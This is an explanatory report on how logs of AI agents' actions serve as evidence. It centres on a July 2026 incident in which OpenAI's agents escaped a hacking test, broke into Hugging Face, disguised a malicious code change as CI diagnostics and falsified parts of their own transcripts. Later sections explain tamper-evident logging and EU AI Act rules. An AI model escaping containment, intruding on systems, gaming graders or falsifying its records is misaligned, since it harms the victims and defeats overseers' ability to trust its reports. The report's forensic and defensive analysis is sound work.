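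## Logs of what AI agents did

A developer's records also matter when its AI systems have done something it didn't intend. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The company running it usually keeps a transcript of each run, which contains the commands, their output and often the model's written reasoning. After an accident, outsiders want to read the transcript, but the company holding it has a stake in what it shows, and the agent may have been able to alter it.

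Both problems arose in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been giving them a hacking test called ExploitGym, and they had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

### Two sets of records that matched

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it already had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.

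Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs it recovered from a third party's computing environment, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. The agents had administrator rights there, so they could have altered the logs. Hugging Face reduced this risk by matching the recovered actions with its own platform logs, which should contain no record of an invented attack on its servers. However, the agents had also gained high-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

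The evidence that identified the agents came from comparing both companies' records. OpenAI reports that its monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside hosting service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It reported that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same hosting account.

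Hugging Face had collected its evidence without knowing that OpenAI was involved, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The public account of the comparison comes mainly from OpenAI, but a company has little reason to falsely blame itself for a break-in.

OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21 and later added dated updates to the same page, supplying the dates itself. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and why its account changed.

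### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from two records that OpenAI supplied. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal software store, with about 1.2 million entries. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts.

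The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had taken the main model out of use, so the investigators could not question it either. They took no payment but used free credits, which they valued at roughly $400,000, for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and the investigators agreed to state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

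OpenAI also chose the period they would study, June 26 to July 13. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the software store and its messages with a fresh copy. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps. OpenAI wrote in its report that it preserved the old store's files on July 5, so someone may still be able to check that assurance.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. To estimate how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. The investigators took 100 random messages, found the exact command behind 93 of them, and believed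 that agents in the set had produced another six.

This is a useful check for selective disclosure because it uses one record to estimate how much is missing from another. It could not reveal an agent that never used the board, or one for which OpenAI had removed both the messages and the transcript. The investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only after receiving the larger set.

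Even the fuller record had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and tested this method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. Crashes and restarts of the agents' computing environments also erased the record of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after joining the board.

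The logs were too long for anyone to read in full in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR had itself proposed a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would also look into which training had caused the behaviour, and the work could take weeks or months.

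### Which findings depend on which records

| Finding | Main evidence | Who held it | Who else examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | Credentials, a server name and an outside account | Both companies | Each company compared its records with the other's |
| The intruders read five customer datasets and no other customer content | Platform logs and recovered agent logs | Hugging Face | Outside specialists supported its investigation |
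| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Reasoning in the transcripts | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems by July 19 | Internal security records | OpenAI | Outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work |

OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its account. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI, and OpenAI's report does not include a separate CrowdStrike report for comparison.

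The victim's logs are better evidence of what the intruders took than of why they took it. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to label the motives of 100 agents as they joined the attack. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring software and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The scoring software was the main interest for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but they had seen the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to guess from the agents' behaviour.

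The developer and the investigators also disagree about tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands or output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones they received. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

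### Why an agent's own account is not a log

Agents also describe their work in messages, comments and summaries. Wijk and colleagues report a case in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code. The agent described the change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". (CI is software that tests code changes automatically.) Anyone who relied on that description would have recorded the attack as routine maintenance.

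The AI system that read the transcript for the investigators then failed to make clear that the change was malicious. A second system, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either system had lied, but they would have misjudged the event if they had relied on any of the three descriptions instead of the recorded actions.

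An agent can also be wrong about its past without deceiving anyone. After a restart erased part of one agent's memory, it found messages on the board that it had sent but did not remember. If an investigator had asked it before then for a list of its messages, an honest answer would have left those out.

### Erasing the key after each entry

An agent could forge the log of its actions by breaking into the machine that stores it, and the company that owns the machine could also forge it. A hash chain alone prevents neither, because whoever controls the machine can alter the log and recompute the chain.

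In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a defence against intruders, which they called forward integrity. The logging machine uses a secret key to attach a tag to its entries, and regularly replaces the key and erases the old one. Bruce Schneier, the same author who quoted Hugging Face's timeline, and John Kelsey published a related design in 1998 that changes the key after every entry. Its core is

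tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, cᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the value of the log's hash chain after entry i, and MAC is a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. F is a one-way function, so anyone who has K₅ can compute K₆, but nobody can feasibly compute K₄ from K₅.

Before logging starts, a trusted verifier receives a copy of the first key, K₁. Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after 500 entries. He finds K₅₀₁, which lets him write any later entry. To change entry 300, he would have to make new tags for entries 300 to 500, but the machine has already erased the keys needed to make them. The verifier can compute all of those keys from K₁ and will notice any tag that does not match.

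Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from the current one, so an intruder cannot read the old entries either. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, one key can cover a whole period, so an intruder can forge the current period's entries.

An intruder can still delete entries from the end. If he removes entries 401 to 500 and stops logging, the remaining tags are all valid, and the verifier may conclude that the machine crashed. He can't resume logging after entry 400, however, because the next entry requires K₄₀₁, which he does not have.

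The scheme does not protect against an owner who secretly keeps K₁. The verifier also has that key and could forge the whole log. Later designs replace the tags with digital signatures whose secret keys change in the same way, so anyone can check the log without being able to forge it. An owner who kept the first signing key can still rewrite the whole log unless an outsider already holds part of it or a hash of it.

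### Trees for large logs

In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a log on the assumption that its operator might cheat. The entries form a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly gives the tree's root to outside auditors. The auditors can then demand inclusion and consistency proofs, as they do with certificate logs.

A tree makes proofs much smaller when a log is large. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving an event was in a log of 80 million might need 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their tree needed about three kilobytes. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

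They also designed a way to prove that a search result is complete. Each node of the tree stores a summary of the entries below it, such as how many involve an outside network connection. If the root commits to a total of 12 and the operator produces only 11, the investigator knows that one is missing. Auditors have to check that the operator has labelled entries correctly, since an attack labelled as routine maintenance would not count towards the total. The same summaries can show that an operator has deleted only entries that were old enough to discard.

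### A checkpoint every ten minutes

Suppose a machine starts logging an agent's actions at 14:00 and sends a checkpoint to an external witness every ten minutes. Each checkpoint contains the tree's root and the number of entries. At 14:27 the agent takes control of the machine and tries to remove two entries, one from 14:06 and one from 14:23.

The agent is too late to remove the first entry, because the witness has held a root that covers it since 14:10. If the log does not use changing keys, the agent can replace the second entry, made at 14:23, recompute the tree and let the 14:30 checkpoint go out on time. The new tree will pass a consistency check because everything up to 14:20 is unchanged. If the machine erases a key after every entry, the agent can delete the 14:23 entry but cannot replace it with a valid one.

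The table compares this agent with an owner who has kept the first key. Checkpoints go out in all three cases.

| Original entries | Intruder from 14:27, no changing keys | Intruder from 14:27, keys erased | Owner with the first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:20 | Cannot change | Cannot change | Cannot change |
| 14:20–14:27 | Can rewrite until 14:30 | Can delete, leaving a gap or an early end | Can rewrite until 14:30 |
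| 14:27–14:30 | Can write anything | Can write anything | Can rewrite until 14:30 |

If the agent stops the log instead, the witness will receive no checkpoint at 14:30, so the witness should raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late or the number of entries falls.

The number of actions exposed between ten-minute checkpoints depends on how busy the agents are. Hugging Face's timeline has 17,600 actions over almost 108 hours, which averages about 27 every ten minutes, with presumably many more at the peak. A checkpoint every minute would reduce the average to about three. A stricter system could hold back each command until the witness has acknowledged its log entry. If each reply took a tenth of a second, the delays for 17,600 commands would total about half an hour, spread over hundreds of agents.

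Checkpoints could also supply the times that the investigators had to reconstruct. If the witness replied to each checkpoint with a nonce, and the machine put that nonce in its next entry, investigators could date every action to within about ten minutes without relying on OpenAI's clocks.

### False entries and missing ones

A sealed log preserves whatever the machine wrote in it. The false "SPOOFTEST" output was already in the transcript when OpenAI's software recorded it, so a hash chain and a witness that timestamped the log promptly would have preserved it like any true line. A developer can make such entries less likely by recording commands and network traffic on machines that the agent cannot reach. This depends on keeping those machines secure, and in July the agents reached systems that OpenAI thought it had closed to them.

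Only logged actions can be sealed. In July, the agents sent some messages through channels outside the board, and the investigators' copy did not include those messages. A hash tree of the board's messages would have shown that the copy was intact, but the messages sent elsewhere would still have been missing.

Other people's records can fill some of these gaps. If an agent sends a request to another company's server, that server may record it too. An investigator can then look for requests that appear in one company's log and not in the other's, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did when they compared credentials. Actions that stay inside the developer's own network may leave no second record.

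### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months, though other laws can change this period. Authorities can request access, but the Act does not require anyone to deposit logs or hashes with an outside custodian, so the logs stay with the organisations whose conduct they may be needed to prove.

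These duties were set to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law has moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even if the logging duties had already applied, they probably would not have covered the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside custodian either.

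Financial regulation has come closer to requiring an outside custodian. For years, US securities rules required brokers that kept electronic records to arrange for an outside party who could give regulators access to them. Since amendments adopted in 2022, a senior officer of the firm can fill that role instead. Even the older rule covered only access and did not require the outside party to hold a hash that would reveal later changes to the records. It is unconfirmed whether any country's AI law requires an outside custodian for agents' logs.

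### Proposals for outside witnesses

The parts for a witnessed agent log already exist. Fassbender's draft specification of September 2026 would let transparency logs date their entries through Bitcoin, and a developer could store its agents' transcripts in such a log. Witness servers could co-sign each root to stop the developer from showing different versions to different investigators. Condrey's typing recorder combines a hash chain with outside timestamps, although it records a person's keystrokes instead of an agent's commands.

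Logging should require little computation. At the speed of Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype, logging all 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline would take about ten seconds of processor time. Sending a 32-byte root every ten minutes over the same period would add about 21 kilobytes. These figures leave out storing the transcripts, which OpenAI was already doing, and keeping the logging machine secure. They are also estimates based on an older system, not measurements of a witnessed log running alongside thousands of agents.

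OpenAI's plan after the attack includes monitoring its models' reasoning more widely and adding new sensors to its research computers. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. The plan does not mention giving logs or their hashes to anyone outside the company.

If OpenAI had sent a witness one root for all its transcripts every ten minutes, with the number of agents running, the investigators who arrived on July 29 could have confirmed for themselves that the transcripts had not changed since the attack. They could also have counted how many transcripts OpenAI had left out. OpenAI could have kept the transcripts secret until the investigators arrived.
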